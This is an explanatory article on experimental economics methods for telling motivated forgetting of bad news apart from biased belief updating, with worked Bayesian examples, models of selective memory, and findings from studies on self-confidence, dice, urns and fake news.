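# Do people forget unwelcome news? How experiments separate motivated forgetting from biased belief updating

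## What the test is trying to find out

People often think better of their own ability or prospects than the evidence they have seen supports, even after poor exam results or discouraging feedback from employers. Psychologists and economists have two main explanations. People may forget unwelcome news sooner than welcome news, or they may remember it but give it too little weight. Economists have begun to run experiments that separate the two. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) described this literature as still in its infancy.

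Suppose a student takes an intelligence test in a group of ten. Before seeing any results, she thinks every rank is equally likely, so she puts her chance of being in the top half at 50%. The experimenter then picks three of the other nine at random and tells her that she scored below two of them. A month later, the experimenter asks for her estimate again, and she says 50%. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019) found a similar pattern on average among students in Bonn, whose confidence had largely recovered a month after bad news.

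Her later answer of 50% fits three explanations equally well. She may never have taken in the news because she clicked past the screen or misread it. She may have understood it but given it too little weight, perhaps because she thought three comparisons prove nothing. Or she may have lowered her estimate appropriately at the time but since forgotten the news.

Theory does not help to choose between them. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat attention, interpretation and memory as psychologically distinct processes with formally equivalent effects on beliefs and behaviour. They mostly describe the process as selective recall, but warn readers not to take that literally. Treating the processes as equivalent simplifies the theory, but anyone who wants to correct the student's belief needs to know which one is at work. Showing her the result again should help if she has forgotten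 it, but would probably do little if she remembers it and has dismissed it.

### How far a piece of news should move a belief

To judge whether the student gave her news too little weight, we need to know the right weight, which Bayes' rule gives. A *signal* is evidence that is informative but can mislead. The three comparisons can mislead because someone who ranks fifth of ten will, about one time in 21, be compared with three people who all scored higher. The *prior* is the probability a person states before receiving the signal, and the *posterior* is the probability they state afterwards.

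The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a signal if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is "I am in the upper half" and the signal is right three times in four. A person in the upper half gets good news with probability 0.75, and a person in the lower half gets it with probability 0.25, so good news has a likelihood ratio of 3 and bad news one third. A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Good news raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and bad news lowers them to 1 to 3, or 25%. The student's case is almost the same, since losing two of three random comparisons should take her from 50% to about 26%.

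The *Bayesian benchmark* is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a particular prior and signal. If a person has the signal fully in mind but states a different posterior, the difference is an *updating error*.

The benchmark depends on the prior, so raw changes in belief can mislead. Someone who starts at 80% should rise to about 92% after good news from the same signal and fall to about 57% after bad news. The fall is nearly twice as large as the rise but still leaves the person above 50%, so optimism after bad news does not prove that they made a mistake.

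Everyone starts at 50% and gets bad news that is right three times in four. Anyone who misses or forgets the news ends up at 50%. With these numbers, it is easy to build three groups that look identical a month later.

| What happened in the group | Average belief on the day | Average belief a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people never took the news in | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone treated the signal as right only three times in five | 40% | 40% |
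| Everyone updated correctly, and 60% later forgot | 25% | 40% |

Asking people what they believe on the day they get the news lets researchers distinguish those who later forget it from those whose updating was biased from the start. Zimmermann had people repeat the news on the next screen to check that they had taken it in.

The table separates forgetting from misjudging too cleanly, because people can remember the news but forget how reliable it was. In the experiment in *The motivated memory of noise* (2025), people who had received bad news rated it as less informative when nobody reminded them how informative it had been. If an experiment measured their beliefs only after a delay, these people would seem to have underweighted the evidence from the start.

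### Wanting a belief and keeping it

A signal is *good news* if it supports what a person would like to be true, and *bad news* if it counts against it. Experimenters therefore need a subject on which people's wishes are predictable. They usually choose something *ego-relevant*, meaning that it bears on people's view of their own worth, and most often they choose intelligence. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) suggest that bias grows with how central a matter is to someone's self-concept, although they also cite similar biases in simple learning tasks unrelated to the self. An ego-relevant subject therefore seems to be a safe choice more than a strict requirement.

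The underlying idea is motivated reasoning, which means that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) separated the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and argued that the second goal works by influencing which memories and rules of inference a person calls up. Someone who wants to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. Kunda argued that this has limits because people also need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. The student could hardly convince herself that she came first, but she might believe that she was unlucky in her three comparisons.

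In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every study claimed as evidence of motivated reasoning could also be explained without motives, an objection that still matters for the design of these experiments. If the student has had years of good marks, a poor result really is more likely to be a fluke, and even a person with no vanity would discount it. Hutmacher and colleagues still list distinguishing motivated bias from other processes among the field's open questions.

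Bénabou and Tirole offer three signs that distinguish motivated thinking from plain error. The first is its direction. A person who is insecure about their ability and simply tends to confirm what they already think should read ambiguous feedback as more proof of inadequacy, but most people read it favorably. The second is that analytical skill doesn't protect against it, and on charged questions such as climate change, more numerate people can be more prone to self-serving conclusions. The third is emotion, since someone who merely reasons badly has no reason to be angry at more data. The evidence on direction seems the most useful. The findings on skill come from political subjects where people start with very different priors, so the old objection applies to them again. None of the three signs shows whether a motive works through memory or through the weight people give to evidence.

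Amelio and Zimmermann distinguish the reasons people want a belief (the demand side) from the means by which they keep it (the supply side). On the demand side, thinking well of oneself is pleasant, confidence can keep people working when they would otherwise give up, and people persuade others more easily once they have persuaded themselves. But beliefs held for these reasons also lead to worse decisions.

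The simplest way to protect a welcome belief is to avoid information that might contradict it. Bénabou and Tirole cite people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. People who cannot avoid the news can still give good signals their full weight and bad ones less, or they can forget the bad ones. The test concerns these last two methods, and it rules out avoidance by showing everyone the news. It works only if participants want the belief, but it does not need to establish why they want it, and Zimmermann takes no position on that. Amelio and Zimmermann note that every study of this kind jointly tests whether a motive exists and whether it biases memory, so a null result may only mean that the participants did not care how they ranked.

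Forgetting alone is not evidence of a motive. *Imperfect memory* covers any loss or distortion of earlier signals, whatever its cause or direction. Suppose 40% of people forget their signal within a month, regardless of what it was, and return to a prior of 50%. The average belief then rises from 25% to 35% after bad news and falls from 75% to 65% after good news. Nobody has deceived themselves, but an experimenter who followed only the people with bad news would mistake the rise for motivated forgetting.

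*Selective forgetting* means that people forget bad news at a higher rate than equally informative good news. *Motivated memory* is the stronger claim that people forget or misremember selectively because they want to hold a certain belief. Selective forgetting could have other causes, so a difference in forgetting rates is only the first evidence for a motive.

### Paying for an honest probability

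All of this rests on numbers that people report about their own minds. A participant might say 90% to look confident, or 50% to get the question over with. Experimenters therefore often pay for accuracy, using a formula that makes the honest answer the most profitable one on average. The classic formula is the quadratic scoring rule, which Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, lists among several now in use. In Zimmermann's version a participant earns, in euros,

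2 − 2 × (outcome − report)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person really is in the upper half and 0 if not, and the report is the stated probability written as a fraction.

A person who privately believes they have a 75% chance of being in the upper half expects to earn the most by reporting 75%. That report earns €1.875 if they are in the upper half and €0.875 if they are not, which averages €1.625 given their belief. Reporting 100% earns €2 or nothing, an average of €1.50, and reporting 50% earns €1.50 either way. In general, a person with true belief *p* who reports *r* expects to earn 2 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*r* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

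The same expression shows that the incentive is weak, since a report ten percentage points from the truth costs two cents on average. The argument also assumes that people care only about average earnings, but a cautious person may well prefer the certain €1.50 that comes with saying 50%. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, dealt with risk by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize, which keeps honesty optimal whatever their attitude to risk.

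In practice this has worked less well than the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it under the binarized rule, with an $8 prize at stake. When the true probability was 80%, reporting 70% instead lowered the chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Participants who saw these figures gave more false reports than those who did not, and their errors tended towards 50%. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, concludes that such payment schemes, despite their theoretical advantages, do not always produce better data than simply asking.

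When a person starts at 50%, a pull towards 50% makes every reaction to news look too small, so it can be mistaken for an updating error. It is less of a problem for comparisons over time. If the pull is equally strong on the day of the news and a month later, it shrinks the movements at both dates, so it cannot by itself make the effect of bad news fade while the effect of good news lasts.

Paying participants for both the prior and the posterior also gives them a reason to hedge, by skewing the second report to offset the first. Zimmermann removed that reason by paying for only one part of the experiment, chosen at random.

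### The steps in order

A full version of the test runs as follows.

1. Choose a subject on which nearly everyone wants the same answer, such as whether they did well on an intelligence test.
2. Ask each participant for a prior, and pay for accuracy.
3. Give each participant a signal that is partly random, so that chance sends good news to some people and bad news to others of the same ability. Have them repeat it back.
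4. Ask some participants for a posterior at once, and compare it with the Bayesian benchmark. This measures updating errors, including any *immediate asymmetry*, a larger response to good news than to equally informative bad news.
5. Let the other participants wait, for a month say, before they state a posterior.
6. Just before that later question, show the original evidence again to a randomly chosen *reminder group* and not to the *no-reminder group*.
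7. Compute each person's *normalised belief change*, which is posterior minus prior with the sign reversed after bad news, so that a positive number always means moving the way the news points.
8. Take the *difference-in-differences*: the change in that number between two conditions for bad news, minus the same change for good news. Suppose that without a reminder the average movement after bad news shrinks from 25 points on the day to 10 points a month later, while the movement after good news stays at 25. The result is −15 points, and the minus sign means that the effect of bad news faded more.

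## What forgetting and misjudging evidence each predict

Because a late belief can fit either forgetting or misjudging, researchers need to work out what each one predicts before they collect data. This is easiest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A person's late belief is then

late log odds = prior log odds + (weight × memory × informativeness)

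Informativeness is the logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio. For a signal that is right three times in four, it is +1.10 for good news and −1.10 for bad news. The weight is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule, 0 for someone who ignores the signal, and between 0 and 1 for someone who underreacts. Memory is 1 if the person remembers the signal and 0 if not, so a group's average is the share who remember.

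Suppose a group that started at 50% received this bad news, and a month later its log odds have moved by −0.44 on average. That is 0.4 times −1.10, so weight times memory is 0.4. The weight could be 1 with 40% of the group remembering, 0.4 with everyone remembering, or anything in between that gives the same product. Asking more people a month later would measure the product more precisely, but it would not separate weight from memory.

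The spread of answers does not reliably distinguish forgetting from underweighting. If 60% of the group forgot the news, answers should bunch at 25% and 50%, whereas if everyone underweighted it, they should bunch near 39%. But real answers are noisy, and someone who remembers the news perfectly and gives it no weight also says 50%.

Beliefs measured on the day let us separate weight from memory, because they reflect the weight alone. If a group moved by −0.55 on the day and by −0.22 a month later, the weight was 0.5 and memory is now 0.22/0.55, or 0.4. This works even if people weight good and bad news differently, as Möbius and colleagues (2022) found in *Managing Self-Confidence*, because we divide the later shift for each kind of news by the same-day shift for that kind. It fails if the weight changes during the month, for instance because people decide the test was silly or forget how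 reliable it was.

### An early self and a later self

The formula does not explain why bad news should fade faster than good. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) offers a reason based on willpower. It models one person at two dates as two players in a game.

1. The early self receives either bad news or no news. No news counts as good news, much as a student who hears no complaints assumes that her work is fine.
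2. The early self can lower the chance that the later self will recall the bad news, possibly at a cost. It cannot invent memories.
3. The later self estimates its ability from what it recalls and decides whether to take on a task that costs effort now and may pay off later.

The two selves disagree about effort because people give too much weight to immediate costs. Suppose success is worth €100, and the chance of success is 25% for the half of people who got bad news and 75% for the rest. The early self correctly judges that someone with a 25% chance should take on the task if the effort costs less than €25. But if the later self values future rewards at only 60% of their worth, it will take on the task only if the effort costs less than €15. Hiding the bad news makes the later self more confident, which helps when the cost is between €15 and €25. But it does harm if the later self becomes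 confident enough to take on tasks costing more than €25.

If every cost from zero to €50 is equally likely, hiding the bad news gains €1 on average from better motivation. The loss from overconfidence depends on how far the later self trusts a blank memory. If it takes a blank as proof that there was no bad news, it puts its chances at 75% and accepts costs of up to €45, for an average loss of €4. This exceeds the €1 gain, so the early self leaves the memory alone and the later self is right to trust it. If the later self instead expects all bad news to vanish, it learns nothing from a blank. It puts its chances at 50% and accepts costs only up to €30, for an average loss of €0.25. Hiding the news is then worthwhile, so the later self is right to distrust a blank memory.

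Bénabou and Tirole prove that when suppressing bad news takes no effort, which habits are stable depends on how biased a person is towards the present. Only honesty is stable if the bias is weak, and only suppression if it is strong. If the bias is moderate, both are stable, and so is a third habit, suppressing only some bad news. Two people with the same moderate bias could therefore differ sharply in how much bad news they remember.

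Suppression here can include lingering over praise or avoiding places and people that remind someone of a failure, as well as pushing a memory out of mind. The model works even if people can only strengthen memories, by rehearsing them, and never weaken them. So when people forget selectively in an experiment, we can't tell from that whether anyone tried to forget.

### How much to read into a blank memory

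In the example above, the habit in between is the one where half of the bad news vanishes. Of 100 people, 50 never had bad news, 25 had it and remember it, and 25 had it and lost it. So 75 people recall nothing, and 50 of them are right to think there was nothing to recall. Bénabou and Tirole write the reliability of a blank memory as

reliability = q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ))

where *q* is the share of people who never had bad news, λ is the share of bad news that people recall, and π measures how far a person allows for their own selective memory. A fully sophisticated later self has π = 1. It gives a blank memory a reliability of two thirds and puts its chances at 58%. A naive later self has π = 0, takes the blank at face value and says 75%. Someone halfway between them says 65%.

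Sophistication makes the 50 people who really had no bad news underestimate themselves by 17 points each, because they also say 58% when they should say 75%. The 25 who forgot overestimate themselves by 33 points each, so the two groups' errors cancel exactly.

Bénabou and Tirole think it is implausible that people are completely naive about their own forgetting, because someone who regularly forgets bad news will probably notice. They quote Charles Darwin, who wrote down every fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. But in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) cite evidence that people are partly or wholly unaware of their memory biases, so Darwin may have been unusual in noticing his.

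Participants in an experiment, however, know that they received a signal. If people forgot only bad news, a sophisticated participant with a blank memory would know that the news had been bad, so forgetting wouldn't help. It can help only if people sometimes forget good news too. Suppose they forget 60% of bad news and 10% of good news, the prior is 50%, and the signal is right 75% of the time. Someone in the upper half ends up with a blank memory 22.5% of the time, and someone in the lower half 47.5% of the time. A blank memory is then mildly bad news, and a sophisticated participant should lower their belief that they are in the upper half from 50% to 32%, while a naive participant stays at 50%.

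The average belief after bad news rises from 25% on the day to 40% a month later if participants are naive, but only to 29% if they are sophisticated, even though just as many have forgotten the news.

Leung (2026) proved in *Memory Manipulation* that a sophisticated decision-maker's average posterior stays equal to the prior, however selective their recall becomes. This decision-maker adds up the log likelihood ratios of the signals they recall, then corrects for the ones they probably forgot. The model is about an advertiser or politician who changes how easily different memories come to mind, but the mathematics does not depend on who does the manipulating. Manipulation only changes how beliefs spread around the average, making very confident beliefs in the favoured direction more common.

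The difference-in-differences therefore detects selective forgetting only when people fail to allow for it fully. Suppose that good and bad news are equally likely, priors are correct on average, and fully sophisticated people's average belief cannot move. Then any rise in their belief after bad news must be matched by an equal fall after good news. In the example, belief rises from 25% to 29% after bad news and falls from 75% to 71% after good news. The normalised belief change shrinks by four points each time, so the difference-in-differences is zero even though people forget bad news six times as often as good. For naive participants, the same forgetting gives a difference-in-differences of −12.5 points. A null result on beliefs thus does not rule out selective forgetting, but asking people directly what they remember could still reveal it.

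### Invented and altered memories

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can lose memories but not create them. *Motivated False Memory* (Chew, Huang and Zhao, 2018) adds a good signal, so the early self can receive bad news, no news or good news. It also allows two distortions of memory: *amnesia*, which turns bad news into no news, and *delusion*, which turns no news into good news.

Forgetting bad news (amnesia) does not raise confidence if people also remember good news they never received (delusion). Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 receive bad news, 40 receive no news and 30 receive good news. If everyone who received no news comes to remember good news, 70 people recall good news, and only those who received bad news can have a blank memory. Someone who understands this will later interpret their own blank memory as bad news. Chew and colleagues show that this holds for anyone who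 is not completely naive.

Their model implies that invented memories should rise steadily with a person's bias towards the present, but forgetting should not. They also model *confabulation*, in which people remember bad news as good, as forgetting the bad news and then filling the gap. That version fits their own experiment, in which false positive memories were related to present bias and forgetting was not. However, Amelio and Zimmermann point out that self-deception can survive in this model without present bias if people care enough about what they believe.

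Remembering a bad signal as good distorts beliefs more than forgetting it. In the formula, memory is 0 for a forgotten bad signal and −1 for one remembered as good. Suppose an investor sees three good and three bad results from a company. Each result has a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether the company is sound. The evidence balances, so an investor who starts with a 50% belief that the company is sound should stay at 50%. If the investor forgets one bad result, the belief rises to 75%. If the investor remembers that result as good, the count becomes four to two and the belief rises to 90%.

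In general, if an investor remembers the total number of results but recalls each bad one as good with probability *q*, the average error in log odds is 2 × *q* × the number of bad results × 1.10. The error grows with each bad result, so the investors who should be most pessimistic have the largest errors. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets in which investors remembered too many good outcomes and too few bad ones. But a value of *q* estimated from beliefs alone, like a late belief, can't separate forgetting from underweighting, because investors who remember every bad result but underweight it can produce the same value.

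### When feedback keeps coming

Most people learn about their ability from years of marks, appraisals and other results, so we might expect them to judge it correctly eventually. Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens when someone keeps receiving feedback, recalls some kinds more often than others, and treats what they recall as everything that happened. Each time, the person forms their belief anew from what they remember at that moment.

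Forgetting all kinds of experience equally does no lasting harm, since the remaining sample still has the right proportions. Selective forgetting does. Suppose someone passes half of their tests, remembers every pass and remembers 80% of the failures. In the long run they believe their pass rate is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 5/9, or about 56%.

If they remember only 40% of the failures, the figure is 71%. More tests make them surer of the wrong number. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if such a person's behaviour settles down, it settles on a *selective-memory equilibrium*, in which every action is the best one given beliefs that best fit the remembered evidence. The result also covers people who know they forget but don't realise their forgetting is selective, provided they draw no conclusions from remembering what they did.

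The error can spread to beliefs about other people. If the same person shares a project equally with a colleague of identical ability, the person overrates their own contribution. The project still succeeds only half the time, which is less often than they expect, so they rate the colleague's ability at 44%.

Over long periods, selective memory looks just like plain overconfidence, in which a person remembers everything but never accepts a low estimate of their ability. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish them. If an employer delivers criticism together with praise about something unrelated, the occasion is less unpleasant and people may remember it more often. Someone with selective memory should then become more realistic, while someone who is simply overconfident should not change.

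Leung's decision-maker, who does allow for selective recall, can also end up badly wrong. If signals are right three times in four, this happens when good news is more than three times as easy to recall as bad. A person in the lower half then recalls more good news than bad, and as signals accumulate they become almost certain that they are in the upper half. They correct for the number of signals they expect to have forgotten, but they do not know how many they received, so the correction becomes too small. Beliefs are still right on average because people with few memories become too pessimistic. Someone who knows that an experiment involved three comparisons can work out how many they have forgotten, so this error matters less in the laboratory than for beliefs formed over a career.

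### Losing the news but keeping the belief

Forgetting a signal need not change the belief built on it, though all of these models assume that it does. A student who lowers her estimated chance of being in the upper half to 25% can forget the comparisons and still remember that she is probably in the lower half. If she later gets good news that is right three times in four, she should move from 25% to 50%, whether or not she remembers where the 25% came from. Under Bayes' rule the last posterior is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains everything from earlier signals that matters for later updating.

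Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested whether people treat their last posterior as sufficient. A spinning wheel selected one of two decks of cards, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange, and participants had to guess which. In one task they drew four cards one at a time and stated a probability after each. In another, they were told a starting probability and drew a single card. Sarnoff matched each answer in the first task to the same person's answer in the second, with the same card and the same or nearly the same starting probability. If people treated their last posterior as sufficient, the two answers would agree.

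When each card pointed to the right deck 60% of the time and the last card agreed with the majority, people who had drawn the cards themselves gave answers 3.8 percentage points more extreme after three cards and 6.9 points more extreme after four. When cards were right 80% of the time, the gap after four cards was 13.6 points. Participants seemed to judge the whole set of cards each time. Even when two later cards cancelled out, their answers were more extreme because they had seen more cards.

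The design made this more likely, since earlier cards stayed on the screen and earlier answers did not. But many people prefer to work this way when they have a choice. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?* (Kang, Agranov and colleagues, 2026), participants could either carry forward their own earlier estimate or see the old signals again, and 68% chose the signals. Most of that group would have accepted a correct estimate from a computer instead, so they mainly seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic. Even when no new signal was coming, 60% of participants wanted to see the old ones again.

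People who recall the evidence when they judge are exposed to selective forgetting in a way that people who stored a conclusion are not. Neither experiment shows what happens after a month, when the evidence is no longer on a screen, or when the evidence is about a person's own intelligence. But they suggest a reason to measure immediate and later beliefs in different people. Someone who states a probability on the day they see the evidence can remember that number, which could protect their belief from the forgetting that the experiment is meant to detect.

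### The predictions side by side

The table below assumes a prior of 50% and a signal that is right three times in four. Each cell gives the average belief after bad news, then after good news. Under selective forgetting, people forget 60% of bad news and 10% of good news. The reminder shows people the original signal just before the late question.

When people have forgotten a signal, a reminder returns their beliefs to what they were just after they first saw it. Those beliefs match the Bayesian benchmark only if people updated correctly at the time. A reminder also distinguishes forgetting from gradually giving the evidence less weight, since the two affect beliefs similarly until people see the signal again. Naive forgetting and altered memories lead to nearly the same beliefs at every stage, so researchers have to ask people what they remember to tell the two apart.

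| Explanation | On the day | A month later, no reminder | A month later, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treat bad news as right only three times in five | 40% / 75% | 40% / 75% | 40% / 75% |
| People forget 40% of all news, good or bad | 25% / 75% | 35% / 65% | 25% / 75% |
| Selective forgetting, naive later self | 25% / 75% | 40% / 73% | 25% / 75% |
| Selective forgetting, sophisticated later self | 25% / 75% | 29% / 71% | 25% / 75% |
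| 30% of people come to remember bad news as good | 25% / 75% | 40% / 75% | 25% / 75% |
| People forget the signal but keep the posterior | 25% / 75% | 25% / 75% | 25% / 75% |
| People remember bad news but later treat it as right only three times in five | 25% / 75% | 40% / 75% | 40% / 75% |
| People underweight bad news from the start and also forget selectively, with a naive later self | 40% / 75% | 46% / 73% | 40% / 75% |

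## Measuring how people react while the news is fresh

People who state a belief while the news is still on the screen have had no chance to forget it. Researchers need to measure these beliefs separately for good and bad news, because a difference in how people first react to the two affects how much they later appear to forget.

Suppose everyone starts with a belief of 50%, the signal is right three times in four, and people give good news its full weight but bad news only half. At first, their average belief is 75% after good news and 37% after bad news, so the normalised belief changes are 25 and 13 points. Within a month, 40% of people forget their signal, whether it was good or bad. The effect of good news falls by 10 points, but the effect of bad news falls by only five because it was smaller to begin with. The difference-in-differences is about +5 points, which wrongly suggests that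 people remember bad news better. If they forgot three quarters of the bad news and only 40% of the good, the difference-in-differences would still be about zero. An experimenter who has measured the immediate effects can avoid this error by comparing the share of each effect that remains.

### A separate weight for each kind of news

Economists usually estimate the weights with a regression in log odds. The version in *Managing Self-Confidence*, which many later studies copied, extends Bayes' rule in this way:

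posterior log odds = *a* × prior log odds + *g* × *L* + error, after good news

posterior log odds = *a* × prior log odds − *b* × *L* + error, after bad news

Here *L* is the signal's informativeness, which is 1.10 for a signal that is right three times in four. The weight on the prior is *a*, and the weights on good and bad news are *g* and *b*. All three weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. An immediate asymmetry means *g* is larger than *b*.

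People who start at 50% might say 70% after good news and 40% after bad news. Their prior log odds are zero, so *a* has no effect. Their posterior log odds are +0.85 and −0.41, which gives *g* = 0.77 and *b* = 0.37. For people with any other prior, *a* affects the result, and a value below 1 means they update as if their prior had been closer to 50% than they said.

Several choices can change the regression's results. When people receive several signals in a row, the "prior" for each signal is their own previous answer, including any noise or habits that shaped it. To avoid this problem, Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, assigned the starting probabilities and used the correct Bayesian belief at each step as an instrument, a stand-in that cannot contain the participant's own errors. Ordinary regression on Barron's data estimated *a* at between 0.86 and 0.93, which would suggest that people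 neglected their priors. With the instrument, the estimate was 0.99 in every group.

A belief of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so researchers have to drop it or replace it with something like 1% or 99%. They also have to decide how to treat answers that move the wrong way, such as when someone becomes more confident after bad news. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, left out the 4.8% of answers that did this, and notes that Buser and colleagues found a larger response to good news only when they counted such answers. If people move the wrong way more often after bad news than after good, leaving those answers out removes part of the asymmetry the researcher is looking for.

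### Studies that found a larger response to good news

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about how their intelligence and looks compared with other people's. After good news, participants updated their beliefs fairly closely to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they paid little attention to how strong the evidence was, and their answers were much harder to predict. They also became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the signal made no difference.

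An average weight would describe these reactions poorly, because some people may have overreacted to bad news while others ignored it. Later authors summarise the result in different ways. Coutts cites it as evidence of asymmetry for both intelligence and beauty, but Barron says the asymmetry appeared for beauty and not for intelligence.

In the main experiment in *Managing Self-Confidence*, people estimated their chance of having scored in the top half on an intelligence test, and received signals that were right three times in four. They gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative, and too little weight to both. Both biases were much smaller when some of them later did the same task on behalf of a robot. Shifting people's beliefs also changed whether they chose to enter a competition. This held equally for people with strong and weak biases, so those who inflate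 their beliefs do not seem to discount them when they have to act.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people who use evidence in their work. At workshops run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they showed participants results about development programmes. Policymakers changed their beliefs more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. People who fund and run programmes may care a lot about whether they succeed, even though the results don't measure anyone's intelligence.

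### The same asymmetry about dice

An asymmetry is only evidence of a motive if it disappears when people have no reason to care. Coutts tested this with 326 people at New York University, each of whom judged four events:

- whether two particular patterns would come up in throws of virtual dice, each with a chance of about 11%
- whether the participant had guessed the average temperature in New York on a random day to within five degrees Fahrenheit
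- whether the participant had scored in the top 15% on a short maths and English quiz

About 30% of participants judged an anonymous partner's quiz score instead of their own. For each event, participants drew a token that gave half of them $80 if the event was true. They then received three signals, which Coutts described as messages from one of three gremlins. Two gremlins always told the truth and the third always lied, so each signal had a two-in-three chance of being right.

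When participants had money or their own score at stake, they gave a weight of 0.59 to signals that the event had happened and 0.78 to signals that it had not. When they had nothing at stake, the weights were 0.58 and 0.81. So people gave more weight to bad news than to good, but they also gave more weight to signals that the event had not happened when the news was neither good nor bad for them.

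The table shows the estimates by event, along with Barron's estimates for a task that involved only money. For Barron, it shows the paper's preferred estimates, which use the instrument and correct for misreporting.

| Study | What people judged | Weight on signals in favour | Weight on signals against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coutts | Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Coutts | Someone else's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 |
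| Coutts | Temperature guess | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Coutts | Two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Coutts | Four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Barron | Urn, nothing at stake | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Barron | Urn, £10 at stake, payments shown combined | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Barron | Urn, £10 at stake, payments shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 |

Coutts found that people gave bad news about their own quiz score 0.24 more weight than good news, but only 0.02 more when the score was someone else's. The gaps were even larger for dice, which have no bearing on anyone's pride. Without the dice, the quiz results would have suggested that people are too hard on themselves. Women also reacted less than men to both good and bad news. Earlier studies had attributed this to self-confidence, but Coutts found the same difference for neutral events.

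None of this is visible in the raw averages. The average prior was 36%, and Coutts's overall estimates imply that someone with that prior would move up to 47% after a favourable signal and down to 25% after an unfavourable one, about 11 points either way. But Bayes' rule would have moved them up 17 points or down 14, so the shortfall was larger for favourable signals.

Coutts suggests that the mix of signals produced part of the asymmetry. The events were unlikely, so 63% of signals were unfavourable, and people seemed to underweight whichever kind they saw less often. In the last round, people who had received one favourable signal and two unfavourable ones gave favourable signals a weight of 0.31 and unfavourable signals a weight of 0.97. For people who had received two favourable signals and one unfavourable one, the weights were 0.86 for favourable signals and 0.56 for unfavourable ones.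 The order of signals also mattered. Among people whose first two signals conflicted, those who saw the unfavourable one first later gave more weight to unfavourable signals, while those who saw the favourable one first treated both kinds alike. Coutts looked for these patterns only after seeing the main results, so they need to be tested on new data.

Coutts also found that in 41% of cases, people did not change their answer at all after a signal, and these cases account for all of the average underreaction. Many people moved about as far as they should have and many didn't move, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that a typical person moved 60% of the way. This matters for measuring forgetting, because a month later, people who never changed their answer would be easy to mistake for people who had forgotten the news.

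### When only money is at stake

Barron's experiment tested beliefs about a random choice instead of participants' ability. In London and Berlin, 222 participants guessed which of two urns a computer had chosen. One urn contained five blue balls and three red, and the other contained three blue and five red. Barron told participants the starting probability of each urn, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths, and then showed them five balls drawn one at a time. Some participants earned £10 if the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn and 10 pence if it hadn't, so a blue ball was good news. Others earned the same amount whichever urn it had chosen.

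Because the urns are symmetric, reactions to good and bad news can also be compared without the regression. Someone who starts with a one-sixth chance of the blue urn and sees a blue ball should say 25%. Someone who starts at five sixths and sees a red ball should say 75%, which leaves 25% for the red urn. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but for people with £10 at stake one ball is good news and the other is bad. None of Barron's 45 comparisons of this sort, within and between groups, was significant at the 5% level, although about two would be expected by chance. Individuals varied widely in how strongly they reacted, but there was no sizeable group of optimists offset by a group of pessimists.

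Stakes also create another problem: people can use their reported belief as insurance. A participant who will get £10 if the urn is blue may report a low probability of blue, to earn at least the accuracy payment if it is red. Barron showed half of the people with a stake a table combining both payments, and the other half a table with only the accuracy payment. Their incentives were identical, but people who saw the combined table reported lower probabilities. Barron then measured how each person misreported known probabilities, such as a 75% chance that the computer would pick a number from 1 to 75, and corrected their answers accordingly. The correction changed the level of beliefs considerably but hardly changed the weights, probably because people shaded their answers by a similar amount before and after each signal.

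### News that should change nothing

In the designs above, people should respond to the signals but usually respond too little, which can hide a small bias towards good news. Thaler (2022) avoided this problem in *The Fake News Effect* by giving people messages from which they should learn nothing.

1. Participants guess the answer to a factual question, choosing a number that they think is as likely to be too low as too high.
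2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong.
3. The source tells them that the answer is higher, or lower, than their guess.
4. Without knowing which source it was, participants state the probability that it was True News.

People say the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than their guess, so each source is equally likely to send either message. The message is therefore no evidence about which source sent it. If people trust "higher" more than "lower", something other than the evidence must be influencing them.

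About 1,000 Americans answered questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their political party than if it did not (standard error 0.6 points). Their trust in messages on neutral subjects fell between these two levels. Thaler found the same result in a new sample a year later.

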